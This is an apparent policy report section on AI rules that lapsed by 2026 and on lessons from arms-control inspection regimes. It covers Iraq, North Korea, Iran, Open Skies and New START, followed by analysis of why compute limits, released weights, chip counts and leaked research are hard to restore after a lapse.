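### AI rules that have already lapsed or weakened

By December 2026, governments and companies had dropped or weakened several AI rules. The five best-known cases all happened within about three years of the rule's adoption. These cases help show what survives when a rule is dropped or weakened, but they don't show how often AI rules fail, because they are well known for having failed. California's SB 53 and the EU's rules for general-purpose models are still in force.

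President Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office and less than 15 months after Biden had signed it. The order had required developers to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, how they protected the resulting weights, and what their safety tests had found. The department had proposed collecting these reports every quarter but had not finished the regulation. No federal law has restored the reporting requirement.

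Documents and offices survived better. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, had written guidance on the risks of generative AI under the order, and companies could keep using it. In April 2025 the White House replaced Biden's instructions on how federal agencies should use AI, but it kept the agencies' chief AI officers and public lists of AI uses. The threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP also returned about eight months after the federal government dropped it, when California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law covers developers of models above that threshold, probably because legislators already had the number in earlier drafts. The threshold serves a different purpose there, since California doesn't require notice of each large training run.

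**The US AI Safety Institute.** NIST set up the institute after the order, and in August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models before and after release. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its first director had left a few months earlier. Its new remit emphasised dangers that testers can demonstrate, such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and assessments of foreign AI systems. It was also meant to guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation.

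The evaluators and the two agreements survived, and in September 2025 both companies described continuing joint tests with CAISI. Of the five, this case comes closest to an institution outliving the policy that created it. It helped that testing for cyber and biological risks served the new administration's aims as well as the old one's. Work on subjects the new remit left out did not have that protection. Because the agreements are voluntary, either company could still end its cooperation if the tests became inconvenient.

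The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and policing, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Requirements for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices were postponed by a year, to 2 August 2028.

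The duties did not technically lapse, because they had never applied. The legal text, the authorities that will enforce it and the Commission's separate powers over general-purpose models all remain. The same amendment added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which began to apply on 2 December 2026. A postponement with a fixed end date is much easier to undo than a repeal, since the duties will apply unless legislators act again. But legislators have shown that they will move a deadline days before it arrives, so a company that has not prepared for December 2027 may reasonably hope for another delay.

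In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind the models' capabilities. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The company still has the policy and the staff who test its models. It now publishes plans for improving its safeguards and reports on the risks of its systems, which may tell outsiders more than they knew before. But the policy no longer includes the one commitment that could have stopped a training run regardless of what competitors were doing. The White House Accord doesn't replace that commitment, because none of its layers of oversight requires a company to stop training when its rivals continue.

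Anthropic could quickly restore the old wording, but it would still face the competitors that made it drop that wording. The promise would probably last only if other companies made it too, or if a law bound them all.

At a summit in The Hague in 2023, more than 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for the responsible military use of AI. About the same number supported a more detailed text in Seoul the following year, but China did not. When governments met again in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the new declaration, according to Reuters, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

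None of these texts is binding, so no country had to withdraw from anything. The earlier declarations still exist, and governments can cite them. But they had no inspectorate or reporting system, and nobody can tell whether any army behaved differently because its government signed in 2023 or stopped signing in 2026. Nine months after A Coruña, Bessent described an understanding on human involvement. Under it, the two most important countries that had declined to support the forum return to part of the subject, but outside that forum and with even less in writing.

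## What arms control and inspection regimes kept after they failed

AI rules are too new to show whether it helps to keep inspectors, records and equipment after a regime fails, but arms control has a longer history. Inspectors lost access to Iraq, North Korea and Iran but kept some of their capacity, and the Open Skies and New START treaties left texts, aircraft and trained people behind. These five cases provide good evidence that keeping such resources makes the rules work better once governments have restored them for other reasons, but almost no evidence that it makes governments more likely to restore them.

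### Iraq: an archive and a list of names

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked the nuclear part, and the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) checked the rest. In October 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating. UNSCOM withdrew its inspectors in December, just before American and British air strikes, and they never went back, as the Council on Foreign Relations recounts.

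A year later the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1284* (1999) replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which took over all of UNSCOM's assets and archives. Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC, so the commission spent almost three years preparing for inspections it couldn't start.

The archive held more than a million documents. According to UNMOVIC's *Seventh quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2001), staff scanned and indexed the files, and compared new satellite pictures with about 15,000 older images to see which sites had changed. They also reread Iraq's declarations and UNSCOM's inspection reports to list every open question, then grouped the questions by subject so that inspectors would know what to ask for when they arrived.

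UNMOVIC acknowledged that the archive covered little after December 1998. Its staff filled in what they could from satellite imagery, published sources and information from governments. They also needed colleagues who understood the old files. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* estimates that perhaps a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff moved to UNMOVIC.

UNMOVIC relied on a roster of trained experts to carry out inspections. In November 2001 it had only 46 professional staff in New York, but it had trained another 180 experts whom it could hire on short contracts when Iraq let inspectors in. This kept costs down. UNMOVIC also put off helicopter contracts and a large field staff until Iraq showed some sign of cooperating (UNMOVIC 2001).

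The inspectors returned quickly. The Security Council adopted a tougher resolution on 8 November 2002, and the first 11 inspectors landed on 25 November, according to UNMOVIC's *Eleventh quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2002). They began work two days later, 19 days after the resolution and almost four years after UNSCOM had left. By then the roster had 267 people.

Until mid-January the inspectors mostly rebuilt their baseline by returning to known sites and recording how the buildings, equipment and staff had changed since 1998. After that they followed up leads. The Arms Control Association's *The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* reports that UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections in 111 days at 411 sites, 88 of them new to inspectors.

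UNMOVIC's preparation probably sped up its deployment less than it seems. UNSCOM had no archive, roster or training programme in 1991, and it still had a team in Iraq within two months. UNMOVIC's three years of work may therefore have saved about six weeks at the start, though that is a lot for a mission that lasted less than 16 weeks. Its inspectors also knew more on arrival, whereas most of UNSCOM's had learned on the job. Even so, UNMOVIC ran short of experienced people, because the field teams and the office that wrote reports for the Security Council wanted the same few.

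The archive couldn't settle the hardest questions because Iraq had destroyed many weapons in the 1990s without UN witnesses, along with the records, and then could not prove the weapons were gone. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, counted at least 100 questions Iraq had not answered, many of them about anthrax and the nerve agent VX. UNMOVIC admitted that the inspections did not shorten the list of unresolved issues, in a report quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*.

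The inspectors established what had happened during the lapse in inspections. Iraq had worked on missiles that exceeded the permitted range of 150 kilometres, and UNMOVIC was destroying them when it had to leave. According to UNMOVIC's own history, once full monitoring had begun, Iraq did banned missile work only between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were in the country. The inspectors found no chemical or biological weapons apart from a few old chemical shells. An American-led team later searched for more than six times as long and could not overturn those conclusions.

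Iraq readmitted inspectors because the Security Council was united and the United States and Britain were threatening to invade. UNMOVIC drew a similar conclusion, that inspectors need the support of the permanent members and that the inspected country will exploit any split among them. The Council split over whether to go to war, and the inspectors left on 18 March 2003. The restored regime had lasted less than four months. It might have made the war unnecessary, but its findings did not prevent it.

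UNMOVIC then stayed ready for a second return to Iraq, on a budget of about $12 million a year. Members of its advisory board worried that more experts would resign, according to UN News' *Iraq*. The Security Council closed UNMOVIC in June 2007 and placed its archives under strict control, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Terminates Weapons Inspectors' Mandate in Iraq by Vote of 14-0-1* (2007).

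### North Korea: ready, and waiting since 2009

The IAEA has lost access to North Korea's nuclear sites twice. North Korea had agreed with the United States to a freeze at five facilities, and IAEA inspectors lived at the Yongbyon complex from November 1994 to December 2002 to monitor it. They returned in July 2007 under a deal among six governments, left again in April 2009, and have not been in the country since.

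In August 2017 the agency formed a DPRK (Democratic People's Republic of Korea) Team. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2018* (2018) quotes the team's four tasks: to improve monitoring of the nuclear programme, keep inspection methods for the known facilities up to date, prepare for the agency's return, and make sure suitable equipment is available. Some member states pay for the satellite pictures and equipment through voluntary contributions.

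Monitoring without access can be ingenious. In December 2023, during a cold spell, analysts saw steam and melting ice where a new reactor at Yongbyon discharged its cooling water. This showed that the water was warm, so they concluded that the reactor had started up. But the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) acknowledges that without access the agency can't confirm how any of the facilities are configured or what they are for.

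The gap in the IAEA's knowledge has grown as North Korea's programme has expanded. In 2018 the agency described its knowledge as limited and declining (Good Morning America). In April 2026 its director general, Rafael Grossi, said that a new building at Yongbyon would significantly increase North Korea's capacity to enrich uranium, but that the increase was hard to calculate without a visit (Dawn, *North Korea boosting ability to make nuclear arms*). Another enrichment hall, near Pyongyang, apparently began operating in January 2026 (Asharq Al-Awsat, *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says*). The team therefore has to plan inspections of plants that its colleagues have never entered.

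The IAEA's preparations have not brought its inspectors any closer to a visit, because the agency doesn't control the conditions for one. The governments concerned must first reach a political agreement, then North Korea must ask the inspectors back, and the IAEA's board must approve. North Korea's leaders reject the agency's authority, and the inspectors' readiness gives those leaders no reason to change their minds. In 2023 North Korea wrote its policy of building up nuclear forces into its constitution.

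Inspectors returned to North Korea in 2007, ten years before the DPRK Team existed, because the governments had made a deal. The mission was small, since inspectors only had to monitor facilities at one site that North Korea had shut down or that they had sealed. Checking the whole programme today would be far harder, and the team's plans could save a lot of time.

If inspectors returned to North Korea, they still wouldn't have a complete record to work from. In 1993 the IAEA found that it could not verify the country's first declaration of its nuclear material, and it has not been able to since. When an inspection regime breaks down before inspectors finish the first count, any later regime starts without a reliable baseline.

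### Iran: how inspectors lose count

*Continuity of knowledge* is an inspector's unbroken record of where controlled items are and what their owners have done with them. Inspectors build it in roughly four steps:

1. The country declares what it has. Inspectors count, weigh and sample it, which gives them a baseline.
2. They seal containers and install cameras, so that nobody can move or use anything without leaving a trace.
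3. On each visit they check the seals and recordings, add what the country has produced, and subtract what it has used or moved.
4. They compare the result with a new count. If the two match, the new count becomes the baseline.

A break in the third step can be impossible to repair. Suppose inspectors count 1,000 centrifuge rotors, the spinning tubes in the machines that enrich uranium, and then lose their cameras for a year. When they return, they count 1,400. If the workshop made 400 rotors that year, nothing is missing. If it made 700, then 300 are somewhere else. The inspectors can't find out which happened by recounting the rotors in front of them.

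This is close to what happened in Iran, which lost the inspectors' trust in stages. In February 2021 Iran stopped much of the extra monitoring it had accepted in the 2015 nuclear deal. Some cameras kept filming, but Iran kept the recordings, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) hoped to get them later and fill the gap in its monitoring record. According to Crisis Group, IAEA head Rafael Grossi warned the agency's board that he was losing confidence that this could be done because Iran would not give inspectors access to the equipment.

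In June 2022 Iran had all the cameras and other monitoring equipment for the nuclear deal removed. The IAEA (2025) reports that as a result it lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stocks of centrifuges, rotors, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and that "it will not be possible to restore" that continuity.

The record of the enriched uranium lasted longer because inspectors still had access to the enrichment plants under Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement, and they visited Iranian facilities almost daily. Then Israel and the United States bombed the plants in June 2025, and the inspectors could not get back in. Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade, and 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched material. Nobody outside Iran has verified the location of either since.

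A partial recovery soon failed. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister reached an agreement in Cairo, and inspectors visited several undamaged sites (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons grade*, 2025). Iran declared the agreement over on 20 November, according to the IAEA (2026). The agency stopped its inspections in Iran after a second war began on 28 February 2026 (Institute for Science and International Security, 2026). Since then, inspectors have visited the Bushehr power plant, in September, but none of the bombed sites.

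Before inspectors could rebuild a baseline for the uranium, Iran would have to file a special report on the material's location, quantity, chemical form and enrichment level. Inspectors would then have to reach the material, measure it and compare the results with the figures from June 2025. Some of it may be in a tunnel complex at Isfahan that the agency has identified as a storage site. Once the figures matched or Iran had explained the differences, the inspectors could apply new seals and restart the record.

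The differences could be hard to explain. Bombing may destroy or bury material, leaving even an honest government unable to account for all of it, and a government that has hidden material can blame the bombing for the loss. Grossi has said that Iran's most highly enriched uranium would be enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. On that estimate, a 10 per cent gap in the accounts, about 44 kilograms, would be enough for one bomb.

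The agency has a partial baseline for Iran's centrifuges. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* reports that the agency had verified more than 20,000 centrifuges at the three enrichment plants before the attacks. But that count covers only installed machines, and the worry is about machines and parts that Iran made after 2021 and never installed there. If Iran let them, inspectors could examine factory records and purchases of special materials and interview engineers, but they would get a range rather than an exact count.

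In his report of 13 November 2026, Grossi wrote that the agency was "fully prepared to resume its safeguards activities in Iran at short notice". Iran ruled out regular monitoring "under the present circumstances", according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The 2025 snapback of UN sanctions has not changed Iran's position. Grossi now proposes small technical steps that might lead back to normal inspections, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

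Iran objects to inspections partly because it says they help its enemies. It accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes, both of which followed IAEA findings. In November it also protested that an American reward of $20 million for information on its nuclear work could tempt inspectors to spy. Iran may be using the argument as an excuse, as Iraq did with allegations that UNSCOM gathered intelligence, but those allegations had some merit. UNSCOM had borrowed its staff from national governments. UNMOVIC put most of its people on the UN payroll instead, and Blix promised that inspectors would accept intelligence from governments but give them none. An inspectorate that hopes to return to a country has to preserve its reputation for independence as well as its files.

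### Open Skies: two aircraft in the desert

The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 lets its members fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over one another's territory. The Trump administration gave six months' notice of withdrawal in May 2020, and the United States left on 22 November. By then Joe Biden, who had criticised the decision, had won the presidential election. Ten days before the exit, former Canadian negotiator Peter Jones suggested that the other members stop the treaty's clock at one minute to midnight on 21 November so that Biden could cancel the withdrawal once he took office. *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal* (Arms Control Association, 2020) describes the idea, which the members did not adopt.

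The US withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty left the Air Force with two observation aircraft and no treaty flights for them to make. In the spring of 2021 it decided to retire them, although the new administration had not yet said whether it would rejoin the treaty. A spokesperson said there was no longer a "mission requirement" and that the Air Force was following its standard procedure for surplus equipment, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Retiring its Two OC-135 Open Skies Aircraft*. The Air Force also planned to dispose of the aircraft's cameras, having just spent $41.5 million on new digital ones, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Open Skies Aircraft Destined for Scrapyard* reports.

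In May the Biden administration decided not to rejoin. By then the first aircraft had gone into storage in Arizona, and the second followed in early June. On 7 June Vladimir Putin, who had hoped Biden would reverse the American exit, signed the law that withdrew Russia too (Donald 2021).

The State Department blamed Russia for the US decision not to rejoin the Open Skies Treaty, because Russia had limited flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border and would not change course, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty*. There is little evidence that the United States couldn't rejoin because it had got rid of its planes. The treaty lets a member borrow another member's aircraft, and the American planes were still recoverable, since the storage crew spent 490 working hours preserving one of them so that it could fly again (MilitaryLeak,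 2021).

Retiring the aircraft made it more expensive to rejoin, and observers took it as a sign that the administration wasn't going to. The most relevant point for AI seems to be that the retirement happened without anyone having to decide that the United States should never rejoin. The budget request for 2021 contained no money for the flights, an office applied the usual rule for unused equipment, and the Air Force had begun to retire the aircraft before the administration announced its decision. A law requiring the Air Force to keep the aircraft and cameras for two years after withdrawal would have prevented the retirement.

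By then, Russia's exit was a bigger obstacle to an American return than the planes. The Open Skies Treaty continues among its other members, but rejoining would no longer give the United States the right to fly over Russia, which was its main reason for belonging.

### New START: the text outlives the inspections

American and Russian inspections of each other's long-range nuclear weapons ended on 5 December 2009, when the START I treaty expired. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* notes that both governments wanted them back. New START, the next treaty limiting those weapons, restored inspections when it took effect 14 months later. The two sides had inspected each other for 15 years and could reuse much of the earlier inspection system. But they had also kept negotiating throughout, so it's impossible to say how much the earlier system helped.

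The second breakdown was slower. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, each side could make up to 18 inspection visits a year, and the host had to let inspectors count the warheads on a missile if they asked. The visits stopped in March 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, some people by then called the treaty a "zombie" because its limits still existed on paper but nobody could check them on site.

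In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty ended. The United States had not responded when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and said it wanted a new, modernised treaty instead, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). Press reports that day described overnight talks about observing the limits informally, but it was unclear whether that would include any verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) found no active negotiations on new limits that month.

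Negotiators who wanted to restore the limits would have plenty to start from. The treaty's protocol sets out definitions and inspection procedures. The Council on Foreign Relations article on New START quoted above cites the chief American negotiator, Rose Gottemoeller, as saying that both militaries had become used to showing each other their forces. Satellites can still count missile silos, submarines and bombers, but they can't see how many warheads are inside a missile, which inspectors used to check.

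The two governments have also lost their regular exchanges of data and the commission where they settled disputes about the treaty. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, warns that without these, each side will plan for the worst. Still, the count should be easier to rebuild than Iran's. Each side has a few hundred launchers, mostly in places the other already knows, and could declare them again and invite inspectors.

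### What the preserved capacity was good for

| Case | What survived | What was lost | Length of the lapse | Did controls return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Archive, about a third of the experienced staff, trained roster | Access, and most information after 1998 | Almost 4 years | Yes, for 111 days |
| North Korea | Dedicated team, inspection plans, equipment | Access, and knowledge of the newer plants | Over 17 years so far | Not since 2009; they did in 2007 |
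| Iran | Inspectors, equipment, records up to the attacks | Centrifuge production record, track of the enriched uranium | Since 2021 for centrifuge production, since June 2025 for the uranium | No, apart from visits to undamaged sites |
| Open Skies | Stored aircraft, a treaty among the other members | American and Russian participation, new cameras | 6 years so far for the United States | No |
| New START | Text, procedures, former inspectors, satellites | Limits, inspections, data exchange, commission | No inspections since March 2020 | No new treaty by March 2026 |

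Inspectors returned to Iraq in 2002, to North Korea in 2007 and to Russian and American missile bases in 2011, and in all three cases governments had first made a political decision to allow it. The IAEA has been about as ready to return to North Korea as any inspectorate could be without access, but it has waited for years. The evidence that a lack of capacity can block a return is also weak, because the closest example, Open Skies, had other problems.

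Readiness can still be worth the money. Political access can appear suddenly and disappear again, as it did in Iraq, and an inspectorate that needs a year to recruit would miss it. If access had a one in five chance of returning within ten years, a body with UNMOVIC's budget would cost $120 million over the decade, or $600 million per expected return, which is a small fraction of the cost of a large data centre.

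These figures should not be read as rates, because the five cases are all famous, all concern weapons and all have the United States as a central party. Even in a random sample, one return in five would be compatible with a true rate between about 1 and 72 per cent. The count also depends on what qualifies as a separate lapse. Including North Korea's first lapse and the gap between the two START treaties would make it three returns in seven.

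### Where AI would be different

An AI inspectorate's archive would go out of date much faster than the files on Iraq did. When UNMOVIC's inspectors reached Iraq, many of the buildings in their files were still standing and the chemistry of nerve agents had not changed. If compute needs halved every year, then after a four-year lapse like Iraq's, a covert project would need only about a sixteenth as many chips as before. Owners would also have replaced many of the chips on the old list. A roster of inspectors who stay in practice would probably remain useful longer than records of their past inspections.

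In Iraq, inspectors dealt with a government that controlled nearly everything they wanted to see, whereas an AI inspectorate would enter buildings owned by companies with trade secrets to protect and customers who rent the machines. A government could agree to let inspectors back in and then find that it had no law to make the owners comply. But companies can also keep a relationship going when governments lose interest, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they continued joint tests with the renamed American testing institute.

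Commerce also leaves records. Iran made its own centrifuges in workshops that outsiders could no longer watch, but most advanced AI chips come from a handful of suppliers that issue invoices, and data centres have electricity bills. Inspectors who returned after three years could use these records to estimate how many chips a country had bought, provided that the companies had kept the paperwork and smugglers had not handled too much of the trade. This would stop working if the country learned to make advanced chips at home.

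The IAEA's methods for uranium have no equivalent for software. The agency can account for uranium because each kilogram is only ever in one place, so if inspectors find all 440.9 kilograms of the stock, they know that none of it is hidden elsewhere. Inspectors who found a copy of a model's weights in one data centre would not know how many other copies existed, so they would have to monitor the chips that could run the model.

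## What cannot be recovered after a lapse

Archives and trained inspectors help governments restore rules, but they can't undo what developers learn during a lapse. An old compute limit, for instance, grows weaker every year as developers find ways to train equally capable models with less compute.

### How fast a compute limit goes stale

The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for those above 10²². Suppose governments adopt it, abandon it and want to restore it five years after it lapses, and that the compute needed for a given capability has fallen threefold each year in between. Developers would then need 3⁵ = 243 times less compute to reach the same capability, so governments would have to lower the ban to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to block it. Under the original text, a run of that size doesn't need approval. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone may keep outside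 a monitored facility, could finish it in three days.

The two thresholds are a factor of 100 apart, so a hundredfold fall is roughly the point at which the old text stops working. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, that takes ln 100 / ln *r* years:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until a hundredfold fall | Ban needed after five years (FLOP) | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
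|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.6 | 3 × 10²² | 22 days |
| 3 times | 4.2 | 4 × 10²¹ | 3 days |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 2 hours |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 10¹⁹ | 10 minutes |

The more cautious measurements are close to threefold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares several. One, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, found that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall each year (95 per cent interval about 1.8 to 6.3). Another, based on what people pay to run open models, gives 3.2-fold a year after allowing for cheaper hardware. The sixfold figure comes from a 2025 estimate that *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites.

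Other guesses are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts the rate at about 20-fold, with an interval from 2 to 200. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls, which is what matters for restoring an old limit. But a 20-fold rate can hardly last, because after five years the ban would have to start at 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which 16 H100s could complete in about 20 seconds.

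The figure may also be much lower. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some improvements, such as the switch to the transformer design behind today's language models, save more compute the larger the training run. Developers were enlarging their runs about fourfold a year, so much of the apparent progress may have come from using a few good ideas at greater scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the gains would have looked far smaller if compute had not grown. *Efficiency vs Capability* cites a breakdown in which improvements that work equally well at any scale cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 2.6 between 2012 and 2023. If only gains like those continued, the ban's threshold would have to fall to about 6.5 × 10²³ after five years, and the old text would still be mostly effective.

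That seems too optimistic. The experiments behind the finding used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated the results to runs 100,000 times larger. They also left out better training data, which Ho thinks explains a large part of the gains. He notes that gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025, scores far higher on a standard test of knowledge than GPT-3 did in 2020, although the two took about the same compute to train. From comparisons like this, he estimates a rate of progress of two to five times a year. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so the gain came at a scale just below MIRI's ban. Still, the finding about scale suggests that progress would slow under a cap and speed up again in a lapse, when companies could go back to larger runs.

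If governments restored the old ban unchanged after five years at the threefold rate, it would allow systems that would have taken 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the lapse began. They would have to lower the ban's compute threshold and also tighten the rules on chips, which depend on it. In the original draft, an unregistered group of 16 H100s needs about two years to reach the threshold. To keep that margin after lowering the threshold 243-fold, inspectors would have to register anything more powerful than a fifteenth of an H100, which is less powerful than a good gaming card. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects rules based on compute to become infeasible if a single consumer card is ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

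A treaty could lower its own limit by a fixed factor every year, but nobody knows the right factor. Ho's interval gives limits from 3 × 10²² down to 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP after five years. Officials would have to find a suitable limit by testing what people could build with small amounts of compute at the time. After a lapse, the MIRI draft's procedure for changing the thresholds would be much more useful than the thresholds themselves.

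### Weights that are already public

Barnett, who also helped to write the MIRI draft, grades 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, along with the training and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. The grades are his judgements and he gives no method for them, but it's hard to disagree about released weights, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

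By one account, once a developer finishes training a dangerous model, a government that deletes it cannot prove the deletion to a rival, even if the weights stayed private. Ordinary training puts copies of the weights on many chips and saves many intermediate versions, and the developer might also have extracted a copy from hardware that was supposed to be secure.

Restored rules would then also have to cover the use of models. That is much harder, because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a few are enough to run it. According to Barnett, the weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, so a group of chips small enough to stay off MIRI's register could hold one of these models.

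Whether a lapse leads to such a release depends partly on how long the lapse lasts. In 2026 the best open models still trailed the best closed ones, by a margin that varies with the test. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models. As a rough guide to the gap, Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to catch up if American companies paused. If open models are six months behind, then by the end of a two-year lapse the public would have roughly what the leading companies had 18 months into it. After a three-month lapse, governments might still be able to stop the release of open models with abilities that only closed models had when the rules failed.

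A published model also reduces the compute needed to train the next one, because developers can train the new model on the published model's outputs, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher model's ability with about 3 per cent of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. A restored compute limit would therefore have to take into account the models that people could use as teachers.

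Published weights stay public for good, but some of the danger may fade. A model that is unusually good at finding software flaws does the most harm soon after its release, and defenders can use it to find and fix those flaws. Help with making a pathogen would stay dangerous for longer, because we can't fix the human body's vulnerabilities the way we fix software.

### Finding the chips again

Barnett rates losing track of existing chips as "difficult" to reverse. Besides sales and power records, inspectors returning after a lapse could use surprise inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence. Scher and colleagues include all three in their plan for the first count of chips.

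Missing chips are harder to find when their owners have spread them across many sites. In the invented case, 50,000 chips went missing during two years when nobody counted them. If they were H100s in one building, they would draw tens of megawatts, and a power company would know where the building was. If they were split into groups of 16, they would be in 3,125 rooms, each drawing about as much power as a few electric cars charging.

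A government could recover some of the missing chips by buying them back. They would cost about $1.6 billion new at 2025 prices. Offering that much, with an amnesty, could attract owners who had only hidden their chips from customs or the tax authorities, but a covert project would not sell. For comparison, Rodriguez and Cox report that the first monitoring hardware for Plan A would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that figure covers only declared data centres.

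Even a government that found every chip would have to convince its rivals that it had, and some may be on military sites that it won't open to foreigners. Barnett also expects governments that see a ban coming to stockpile chips. So talks about restoring the rules could make the next count harder, unless the parties start counting before they negotiate.

Hidden chips wear out, but waiting for them to fail works only if the restored rules also slow the research that reduces the compute needed for a given capability. If a fifth of the original stock fails each year while the compute needed falls threefold each year, then after four years the remaining fifth can do about 16 times as much as the whole stock could at the start.

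New chips are much easier to track than old ones. A restored regime could count every chip made after its first day, and the uncounted ones would become a smaller share of the total each year. Barnett would prepare for this by keeping the supply chain concentrated and by steering small customers toward renting computing power instead of buying chips. He also suggests designing the next generation of chips to work only while their location can be verified.

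### Research that others have already read

Plan A's compulsory publication also informs covert projects. A supplement to the plan, *AI 2040 transparency plan*, compares that policy with two more secretive ones. Under "filtered transparency", researchers work inside a guarded site but can go home, and auditors release edited reports. Under "algorithmic security", the researchers and auditors can't leave or send anything out. The supplement estimates how much algorithmic progress would leak in each case, and one of Plan A's authors has turned this into a share of all progress that covert projects could use:

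| Policy | Algorithms leaked | Weights leaked | All progress usable by covert projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% |

The last column assumes that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute, and that the second half leaks only when weights do. For total transparency this gives 0.5 × 67 + 0.5 × 10, or about 38 per cent. The paper's own table labels the algorithm figures as the fraction "defended", which must be a slip, because the supplement gives the same three figures as the fraction leaked. If companies had defended 67, 47 and 14 per cent, the totals would be about 22, 27 and 43 per cent, and locking researchers in would leak more than publishing everything.

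The supplement calls its estimates very rough and asks security experts to make better ones. The results depend a lot on the assumed half-and-half split. Under Davidson's alternative, where nearly all progress comes from software, full publication would give covert projects about two thirds of that progress.

The figure for weights also looks fragile. The research sites could send out about one megabyte a second, enough to transfer a one-terabyte model in less than 12 days. For models of today's size, the plan therefore depends mainly on the public noticing the transfer, since anyone could inspect a copy of what the sites sent out.

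All three percentages apply to a deal that is still working. The 7 per cent is the least likely to hold after a breakdown, because it requires researchers to stay isolated, and once the deal ended they would leave with what they remembered. RAND notes that, unlike weights, such insights exist in conversations and people's memories as well as in code and documents. Secrecy would therefore delay the leak more than prevent it, though a delay would still help if covert projects are the main fear. Large datasets are harder to memorise and might stay secret.

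### Whether know-how can be lost

Published methods may be less useful than they look if they also require skills that nobody has written down. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that nuclear weapons design depends on such "tacit knowledge", which people learn from one another and by trial and error, much as they learn to ride a bicycle. If designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be uninvented, and anyone who wanted them back would have to reinvent much of the design process.

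The best evidence in the newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* is how long it took to copy the first bombs. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists were excellent and Stalin gave them top priority, but they needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several of its scientists had worked on the bomb.

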